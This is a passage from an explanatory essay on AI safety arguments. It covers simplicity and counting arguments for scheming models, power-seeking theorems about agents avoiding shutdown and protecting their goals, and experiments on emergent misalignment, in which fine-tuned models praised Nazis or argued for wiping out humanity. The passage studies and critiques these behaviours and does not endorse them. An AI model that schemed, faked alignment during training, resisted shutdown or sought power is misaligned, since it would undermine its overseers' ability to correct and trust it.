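Kirk also objected to the comparison of objectives. A schemer can only behave as training rewards if its world model contains a full description of the training objective and some way of looking it up. An internally aligned model can use the same description, so its objective need only refer to that description. Hubinger counts the description towards the complexity of the internally aligned model's objective, even though every model in the comparison already has it.

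In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith tries to quantify what remains. He first supposes that a model does have to store a separate copy of each concept in its goal. If a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save no more than a millionth of the network's weights.

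But the schemer needs the concept anyway, so it saves only the difference between pointing at one concept and pointing at another. Carlsmith imagines a world model with 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit number is enough to label each one uniquely, so an efficient pointer to a typical concept needs at most 50 bits. If each bit takes one weight, a schemer saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith still thinks schemers probably have somewhat simpler goals, because so many goals would lead to scheming that training can use whichever is easiest to point at, but he expects the difference to be very small.

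Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a model which uses fewer weights for its goal has more left for its task, so it scores higher. In that case, 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. If training instead works like a draw from a prior in which each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is favoured by about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, so his conclusion is consistent, but he can't show from the arithmetic alone that the advantage is negligible.

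He has other reasons for doubt. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to defect, and the machinery for this may itself take up weights. If it does, Hubinger is wrong to assume that the optimisation procedures are the same length. The argument also implies, oddly, that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. In common stories, schemers want something closer to the training task, such as gold things for all time. One could reply that concepts that matter in training become easier to use as goals, but this would make the intended goal easier to use as well.

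### Simple in which language?

A count of bits also needs a language to count them in. The standard theory of how to turn description lengths into probabilities comes from Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. It starts with a *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other computer if its input begins with a suitable translating program. Suppose we feed such a machine, U, an endless string of coin tosses. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

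M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that makes U print x, possibly followed by more

The sum leaves out any program that extends one that already prints x. Short programs contribute most, so strings with short descriptions get high probabilities.

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own prior. But if machine U can imitate machine V with a translating program of c bits, then U can print with n + c bits anything V can print with n. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) states that U's prior for any string is at least 2^(−c) times V's. This factor depends on the two machines but not on the string. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field deal with this dependence on the machine by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. For instance, after a long enough run of 1s, every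 such prior gives a probability close to 1 that the next bit is another 1.

A constant that is negligible in the long run can easily outweigh a difference of a few bits. Suppose the simplest scheming goal takes 40 bits in one language and the intended goal takes 50. If translation can add up to 100 bits in either direction, the scheming goal could take 120 bits in the other language and the intended goal 60. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only if the original difference is more than 200 bits.

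*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives an example of such a reversal. In a natural language, a string of all 0s is simpler than a string that starts with 0s and switches to 1s. In a "gruesome" language the reverse is true, so someone who has seen only 0s may have no reason to expect another. The usual defence is that the priors converge as data come in, but data can change the relative probabilities of two hypotheses only if they predict different things. A schemer and an aligned model give the same answers throughout training, so no amount of training data changes the relative probabilities set by the choice of language.

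The choice of universal machine matters more for acting than for predicting. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine changes the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence by no more than a constant. No such guarantee exists for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions, and a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences. Requiring a machine that is easy to program on some standard reference machine still leaves somebody to choose the reference machine. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) takes the view that no prior is truly universal, because a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely.

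Carlsmith says he doesn't know when the constant matters for an argument about scheming. He prefers to measure simplicity by counting the weights a network uses, rather than by imagining how long its program would be in a language such as Python. This helps because training adjusts weights. It also turns the choice of language into something experimenters can study.

### Counting time as well as length

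Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, which gives low probability to strings that take a lot of computation to produce. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proved that one version predicts well when a computer can estimate the true probabilities reasonably quickly. A computer can also calculate this version, though extremely slowly, whereas no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly.

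Hubinger concedes that speed counts against schemers. A schemer has to work out that pleasing its developers now will serve its own goal later, while an internally aligned model does the task directly. Whether this makes the aligned model more likely overall depends on how steeply the prior penalises time. Suppose the schemer is 10 bits shorter but needs 5% more computation. If we divide each model's probability by its running time, the schemer is still 975 times as likely as the aligned model. But if we instead halve the probability for every extra 0.25% of computation, the schemer's probability is halved 20 times, and the aligned model becomes 1,024 times as likely as the schemer.

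The forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* likewise considers whether a strong enough speed prior could eliminate the extra reasoning that deception needs. It also gives the rebuttal that large models trained on many tasks may learn general ways of finding solutions quickly. These may tend to find the simplest solution to each problem, which would restore the preference for simplicity.

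Hubinger doubts that developers could use a strong speed prior. He points to a translation experiment that varied the size of the network. The smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new sentences, and larger ones did better. He infers that real data come from simple processes and not from fast ones, so developers who want capable models will move away from favouring speed. But a smaller network has fewer weights and also does less computation. If we measure simplicity by the number of weights, as Carlsmith suggests, the smallest network that fits is also the simplest, and the same results seem to count against favouring simplicity.

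### What random weights compute

One can find out which functions are simple for a network to represent by drawing its weights at random and recording which functions come up. The result is relevant to trained networks only if training resembles a random draw among the weights that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using small networks, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method).

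They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then recorded its answers on 100 new images. They counted each possible list of 100 answers as one function, which makes 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training data. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights. For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks with no training errors. This is impractical to do directly, so they drew a million samples from an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

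The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and a few dozen accounted for 90% of each. The average error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random draws, although fewer than one in 10^24 of the possible functions gets three or fewer of the 100 images wrong. Similar results held for other training methods, and for film reviews and pictures of clothes. So for these networks, a draw from a prior is a good first approximation to training, provided the draw is over weights. A draw over functions would get about half the images wrong.

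Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined the prior itself on a task small enough to analyse in detail. The network takes seven bits and returns one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its string. After 100 million random draws of the weights, the probability P(f) of a function f roughly obeyed

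P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that do not depend on the function. Since this is only an upper limit, a simple function can still be rare.

The steepness of this fall matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If each function's probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for a level grows as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

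The researchers could change the steepness by changing the spread of the random weights. With a narrow spread, the levels of complexity were nearly equally likely. With a wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them so heavily that the network mostly produced complex ones. The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors. When it was very complex, both did badly. Wider spreads also worsened performance on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

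This is strong evidence that simplicity bias helps small networks generalise, because performance changed when the experimenters altered the bias. It also avoids a problem that Carlsmith saw in a theoretical version of the bound. If we already know which weights are probable, we can assign short codes to the most probable functions, which makes "probable functions have short descriptions" true of any distribution. A compression method that doesn't use information about the weights could have given a different result. Carlsmith found earlier experiments of this kind more substantive than the theorem.

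The network with the wide spread also shows a weakness in Hubinger's comparison. He represents each kind of model by its simplest member, which is safe only if, as complexity increases, probability falls much faster than the number of possible models grows. His later reply to Belrose and Pope did not compare only the simplest members. In the earlier example based on that reply, the aligned goal was simpler than any scheming goal, so such a comparison would have favoured the aligned model. But the scheming goals together were more probable than the aligned goal.

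### How much room a trained network takes up

Larger networks have far too many possible functions to sample this way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead measured the region around a single trained network in which other weight settings behave almost identically. Their software moves from the trained weights in a random direction until the outputs have changed by more than a set amount, then records the distance. It estimates the region's volume from many such distances, counting each part in proportion to how likely the initial weights are to fall there. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the chance that random initial weights fall in the region at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits.

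Scherlis and Belrose also tested whether networks that generalise badly occupy less volume. They trained one image network with 3.4 million weights in the ordinary way, and "poisoned" another by rewarding mistakes on a separate set of images, much as Goldstein's group had done. Both fitted the training images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the ordinary network only after about 30,000 steps. It ended with the smaller volume, as they had predicted. At about the same point as the crossover, the losses (measures of error) on the poison images and on a set of validation images diverged strongly. They explain that the poison at first only slowed learning, and that a network that has learned less occupies more volume. Volume is therefore a sensible guide to generalisation only among networks that have learned the training data about equally well.

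They call their results broadly consistent with the *volume hypothesis*, which says that training mostly finds solutions that generalise well because these fill more of the space of weights. They think its strongest form, in which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to the prior and the fit to the data, is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume determines which broad region training ends in, but not where it ends within that region.

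These estimates are much too coarse to test Hubinger's claim. An advantage of 10 bits is only three orders of magnitude, and one of 10,000 bits is about 3,000. Measuring in purely random directions usually gives a volume that is millions of orders of magnitude too small, because a few directions in which the region stretches very far contribute most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose improved on this by favouring directions in which the weights matter less, but they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

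### From simple functions to simple goals

The experiments on odd and even digits defined a function only by its list of answers, so a schemer and an aligned model that gave the same 100 answers would have counted as the same function. Any preference for simple lists would have favoured them equally. To apply the result to scheming, researchers would have to sort the weight settings that give the same list by the goals that produced the answers, or compare behaviour in situations where the two models act differently.

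A bias towards simple functions helps a network predict well because many patterns in the world are simple. As Carlsmith points out, this explanation does not carry over easily to goals, because there is no true goal in the world for the model to discover (unless some form of moral realism is correct). A bias towards simple goals might still arise as a side effect, much as someone who thinks there are no moral facts may like simple moral theories out of habit.

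What counts as simple for a network also depends on its training data. Hubinger illustrated inductive bias with networks that could classify objects by colour or by shape, and said that they always use colour. A commenter, TurnTrout, replied that the similar bias towards texture over shape comes from training on small random crops of each picture, which often cut off the shape but keep the texture. With larger crops, networks learn shape. Hubinger answered that data and inductive bias both matter. That is surely right, so we can't rank goals by simplicity without knowing what the model was trained on.

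Finally, a large model's goals may form late, when its weights are no longer random. The prior in both sets of experiments describes an untrained network, but developers usually train a language model on text before they train it on tasks. The later training starts from weights that already contain concepts such as reward and honesty, and researchers have begun to compare narrow and general solutions from that starting point. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

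Scherlis and Belrose propose, as future work, measuring the set of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, rather than the region around the final weights. The size of that set is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so measuring it would come closer to answering the question. To apply this to scheming, one would first need a way to recognise scheming.

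## The symmetry argument that most goals favour seeking power

The counting and simplicity arguments are about which goal training will give a model. That matters less if nearly every goal leads to the same dangerous behaviour. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for instance, can calculate more of them if it stays switched on and acquires more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue means such as survival and resources, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. He took it as a reason to think that creating a superintelligent AI would by default end in an existential catastrophe.

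*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this idea. It compares goals that differ only in which outcomes get which rewards, and shows that in many environments most of these goals favour keeping options open.

### Six ways to assign three rewards

A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), gives a small example based on a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, they run into a ghost and die. If they go right, they can reach either a cherry or an apple. The game ends when the player reaches any of the three. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in some order.

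| Ghost (left) | Cherry (right) | Apple (right) | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, simply because two of the three endings are on the right.

We can also prove this without listing every case. If an assignment makes the ghost the best ending, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours left therefore gives two that favour right, and no two swaps give the same result. So at least twice as many assignments favour right as left.

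A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the environment. A *permutation* rearranges which states get which numbers, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions that permutations can turn it into. The six rows of the table are one orbit. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many favour the first as favour the second. This is a weak sense of "most", because an even split is enough. If all three endings are worth 5 points, the orbit has a single member, which favours neither action, and the condition still holds. They therefore prove separately when the opposite claim fails, which shows that not every orbit is evenly split.

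### What the theorems cover

The environments in the theorems are *Markov decision processes*. Each has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to any particular next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possible futures after the first action include a copy of those after the second, with the states relabelled, then most reward functions favour the first action. This holds however heavily the agent discounts later rewards, but few environments contain an exact copy. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, comparing the states or cycles of states where it could settle is enough. Most reward functions then favour settling somewhere in the larger set.

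Turner and colleagues apply this second result to shutdown. A machine that nobody will restart stays off, so the model represents shutdown as a single state with no way out. If the agent could settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay for ever at one particular spot in the middle of a room. But a robot can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, which it cannot do with shutdown.

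They define the power of a state s as an average over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V\* is the total reward that the best policy collects from there, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

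Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, so it depends on which goals are included. If only shutdown ever earned a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. An action that leads to more power is also not always optimal. In one small environment with random rewards, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is the best choice only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

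Real AI systems rarely behave optimally, so Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to other decision-making procedures with an adjustable input, such as a reward function. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if permuting its input can change the outcome from one in A to one in B. Suppose that each input leading to A has n permutations that lead to B, and that all these permuted inputs are distinct. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A.

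In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's first move can be down, up, left, right or a jump. For an agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four moves as favour down.

Very simple procedures can be retargetable too, though one that always picks the ghost is not. One procedure in the paper reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another ignores rewards and picks one of the three endings at random, so Pac-Man survives two times in three. The random procedure has no desire to survive, so a tendency to "seek power" in this sense doesn't require wanting anything.

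Turner and Tadepalli argue that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can produce agents for many tasks. They speculate that changing the reward function would change a trained agent's goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings of the reward function would produce agents that seek power. But a method that responds so reliably to the reward function would also help developers produce the agent they want.

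### From a share of reward functions to a probability

If someone drew the reward for each ending independently from the same distribution, the six rows of the Pac-Man table would be equally likely, and the probability that right is best would be exactly 2/3. The symmetry would then come from the process that generates the rewards, as it does with a well-shuffled deck, but developers do not choose rewards this way.

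Suppose developers want an agent that goes left, and they choose each of the two reward functions favouring left with 45% probability and each of the other four with 2.5% probability. Four of the six reward functions still favour right, but an optimal agent would go left 90% of the time.

The theorems also cover probability distributions over reward functions. For any distribution, at least as many of its permuted versions favour right as favour left. This does not solve the problem, because the distribution that describes what developers do may be one of those that favour left.

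Turner and colleagues acknowledge the gap, noting that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although developers may be more likely to specify some members than others. They write that, with no other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. But we also know that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it depends on how well developers can specify what they want, which the theorems do not cover.

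Turner and Tadepalli themselves note that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise its reward. The reward changes the network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else in new situations. So even if we knew how often developers choose each reward function, we would still need to know what kind of agent training on each one produces.

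### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states the probabilities explicitly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could go is assigned a number representing how much Sia would like it. Gallow assumes that the numbers all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and that they are independent of one another.

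It follows that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But with three or more, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If Gallow also assumes that the numbers follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Her expected utility for an act is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages tend to lie closer to the middle than single values. The standard deviation of this average is σ√(Σp²), where σ is the standard deviation for a single outcome and the p's are the outcomes' probabilities.

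For example, suppose two acts each have one certain outcome and a third has four equally likely outcomes. The standard deviation for the third act is σ/2. It is the best act about 28% of the time, and each of the others is best about 36% of the time. So this bias can be fairly small, and it is not obviously a bias towards power. Gallow points out that Sia may not be able to predict what she would do after enhancing her own intelligence, so this bias could make her less likely to enhance it.

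Sia's second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She could reach three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If how much she likes each one is drawn independently from the same distribution, then, by the same calculation as in the Pac-Man example, her favourite will be one where she keeps her desires two times in three.

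The third bias is towards acts that give Sia more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, and how much she likes each prize is random and independent of the rest. Today's prize will be her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait.

But an option that leaves more choices open can be more dangerous. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at most weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. An act can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. Someone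 asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Jeremy Gillen, commenting on an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected to Gallow's comparison of individual plans. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. On Gallow's assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan. But nearly all of the best plans could still start by improving technology. To find out whether Sia will do that first, we have to compare all the plans that start that way with all those that do not.

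The Pac-Man example shows that Gillen is right about the logic. The ghost is as likely to rank above the cherry as below it, yet right is the better first move two times in three. Gallow's third bias captures this when one first move leaves more choices open. Earlier in the exchange, Gillen described a simple environment in which an agent could improve its technology or gain resources. Gallow replied that plans for gaining power might be more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger there.

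Gillen also proposed a version of this environment in which improving technology makes later changes ten times as large without altering the number of choices or adding any uncertainty, so neither bias applies. Whether Sia prefers technology in this version depends on how we draw her desires. If every complete plan leads to a different world, and she values each world independently, then the best plan is equally likely to start with any of the available actions, and technology has no advantage. But if she values similar worlds similarly, larger changes let her reach worlds that differ more from the present one, so the best world she can reach is likely to be better. Gillen had suggested random desires of this second kind. Another commenter thought Gallow's assumption of independence was unrealistic, because someone who wants a cup of tea hardly cares about the position of one distant atom.

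So two ways of drawing desires "at random" give different answers about whether Sia will improve her technology. The commenter who criticised independence argued that the only non-arbitrary probability distribution over goals is the one that developers' actual training procedures produce. Gallow likewise calls for empirical work on what AI systems will want, or whether they will want anything.

### Splitting one state into many

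In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions what the theorems measure. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In one of them, for example, it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

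We can reproduce the effect in the Pac-Man example by replacing the single ending on the left with three. The right has two endings, so if all five have different rewards, going left is best in three-fifths of the possible orderings.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues could respond in two ways. They could accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make an agent harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second response, but it would require them to stop treating every permutation of rewards as equally relevant.

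Describing states in more detail can also remove the majority. Suppose Pac-Man lasts for a fixed number of button presses, and each state includes a record of every button pressed, even those that do nothing because Pac-Man is dead. A dead Pac-Man then has as many possible futures as a living one. If each record has its own independent reward, going left is best as often as going right. We would normally reject this description because hardly anyone cares which useless buttons a player pressed, but that reason relies on knowing something about what agents care about, and the argument was meant to predict behaviour without that knowledge.

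### Finding power useful and pursuing it to catastrophe

Thorstad's other main criticisms concern whether these results predict a catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he separates three claims, from weakest to strongest: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Predicting a catastrophe requires the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

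In the theorems, an agent's reward function includes everything it cares about, so if disempowering humanity is optimal for the agent, its scruples are too weak to outweigh the benefits. But we still need to know how many trained agents would have strong enough scruples, and we cannot learn that by permuting rewards.

Thorstad also criticises what he calls *designer neutrality*, the practice of assuming little or nothing about the people who build the system. A different kind of model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, illustrates the problem. In it, an agent divides resources among regions of the universe and gives each region a weight. If humans live in a region with a low weight, the agent will take their resources if those resources do more good, by its own standards, elsewhere. But if the designers give the humans' region a high weight, the same mathematics implies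 that the agent will move resources into it.

Thorstad accepts that choosing a good reward function might be difficult, but says that this needs an argument. His 2026 paper discusses some of the evidence. In one experiment, developers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. These cases show that a reward can fail to produce what its designers intended, but not how often this would lead to a goal as extreme as disempowering humanity.

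Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as models get more capable and train in more varied environments. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, since a scheming model would give the same answer.

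The 2026 paper illustrates the objection to permutations with an example about Thorstad. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime is the best choice. Adding more possible crimes would raise the proportion. Yet this gives us almost no reason to think that he will commit a crime, or that he could easily have become someone who would. His values came from his genes, upbringing and experience, which do not make every permutation equally likely.

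The analogy is a persuasive reason not to infer behaviour directly from the count, but it does not show that an AI system's training will be as reliable as a good upbringing. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning were far from perfect. But he acknowledges in the 2024 paper that an agent can understand that others consider an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

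The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a more favourable view of instrumental convergence. In 2025 he found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thought the claim's predictive value might be limited, because we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. The theorems have a similar limit, since they do not rank two actions when neither action's set of possible futures contains a relabelled copy of the other's.

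Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it need not. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's goals from choosing the goals themselves for good reasons. On their view, abandoning a goal is not in itself neglecting the means to a goal one has. If an agent gives up the goal of making paperclips, it no longer has that goal, so it is not irrational for it to stop making them.

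This conflicts with the second bias that Gallow found, at least if the agent can foresee what will happen after its desires change. Sia uses her current desires to compare the prize she would get after changing them with the prizes available if she keeps them. By that standard, changing them often leads to a worse outcome. Southan and colleagues could still be right that an agent whose goal lapses has made no mistake. Neither argument gives a rate at which trained systems will protect their goals, since training may produce agents that are not fully rational in either sense.

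### How one could test the claim

Turner has since become a critic of this style of argument and now describes both power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments. The mathematics is still correct, but Turner's view of training has changed. Turner says that assuming reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward led to thousands of misdirected hours proving theorems about power. Turner now thinks a sound argument would have to estimate how much of the space of network weights leads to the behaviour in question, which is much harder than counting functions or goals.

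Turner still worries that people will deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large-scale tasks, and that competition will push companies to automate important decisions. Power might well be useful to an agent with an ambitious task. This concern is more specific than the claim that most possible goals favour power, because it starts from a kind of goal that people have reasons to give an AI.

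To test the general claim, researchers would need to count how many trained agents seek power. They could train several hundred agents with the kinds of reward that developers use, varying the random starting weights and the training tasks. They could then place each agent in new situations where it could avoid shutdown or acquire resources that its instructions did not mention, and record how many do either. In some situations, the extra resources should be useless for the task, to distinguish agents that seek resources as a means from those that collect them out of habit.

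The same experiment could test whether counting options predicts how agents behave. Researchers could replace a single shutdown state with fifty that differ only in a trivial way, such as screen colour. Many more agents should accept shutdown if the number of options drives their behaviour, but the change should make little difference if their trained goals do. Either result would apply only to the kinds of agent and training tested, but it would give a frequency per trained agent, which no theorem about permutations can provide.

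## Emergent misalignment, a failure researchers did not predict

Researchers have failure rates from trained models for one kind of misbehaviour that hardly anyone had predicted. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. The examples contained only requests for computer code and the code itself. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, suggested violence as a quick way to make money or argued for wiping out humanity. The team called this *emergent misalignment* and, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, discovered it by chance.

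### Insecure code and its controls

The training set had 6,000 examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces them back to the Sleeper Agents experiment. In each example, a user asks for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user did not ask for, without mentioning it.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions, such as which historical figures to invite to a dinner party. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked these eight after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

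The team also varied the data to find the cause. Team member Owain Evans described two of these controls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When they removed the security holes, the misalignment went away. When they kept the holes but had the user request them for a computer security class, it mostly went away too. So insecure code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the assistant was slipping it to someone who had not asked for it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* summarises another control, in which training a model to accept harmful requests did not produce the effect either.

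### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who did not know the results. The researchers judged how surprising each result on a long list would be, with the real results mixed in among other plausible ones. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans's description of the survey.

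The survey was useful almost immediately, because a number of people on Twitter said they had expected the result all along. Mowshowitz thought most of them were misremembering their earlier views, and Evans could cite the survey in reply to one of them. But the survey was small, and its surprise ratings are not probabilities. A high rating also means little unless the same people found the invented results less surprising. And because the list included the real result, the survey could only test how likely respondents thought it was, not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

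Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation, though one could easily have been produced for either outcome. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, remarked that becoming broadly evil seems a bigger departure from a model's default personality than becoming slightly evil, which suggests that training would produce only the smaller change. Evans gave an argument for the larger one. An assistant that is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else is a very weird character, and the text a model first learns from contains few such characters, so a generally bad assistant is more probable. Both arguments favour the simpler outcome, but Qureshi judges simplicity by how much the behaviour changes and Evans by how odd the resulting character is.

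### Training a model to be bad at only one thing

A group that included Anna Soligo and Edward Turner (a different Turner from the one who proved the power-seeking theorems) looked for cleaner examples of the effect. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got higher rates of misalignment than with insecure code (Quanta Magazine, 2025). To find out why models learn the general lesson when the narrow one would fit the data, they needed a model that had learned only the narrow one.

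In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo and Turner explain that it was hard to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only one-sixth of the mix was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to bring general misalignment to zero, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

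The researchers succeeded in confining the bad advice to medicine when they penalised the model during training for changing its behaviour on non-medical questions. The penalty was based on the *KL divergence* between the new model and the original on those questions, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

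They compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, each of which left the original weights alone and trained only a small addition to one of the network's 48 layers. They first measured *efficiency*, the ability to reach a low loss with a small addition, by scaling each addition up and down and recording its loss on the medical training data at every size. The narrow solutions usually needed to be larger than the general ones to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher.

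The second measure was *stability*. They mixed each trained addition x with noise y at right angles to it,

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

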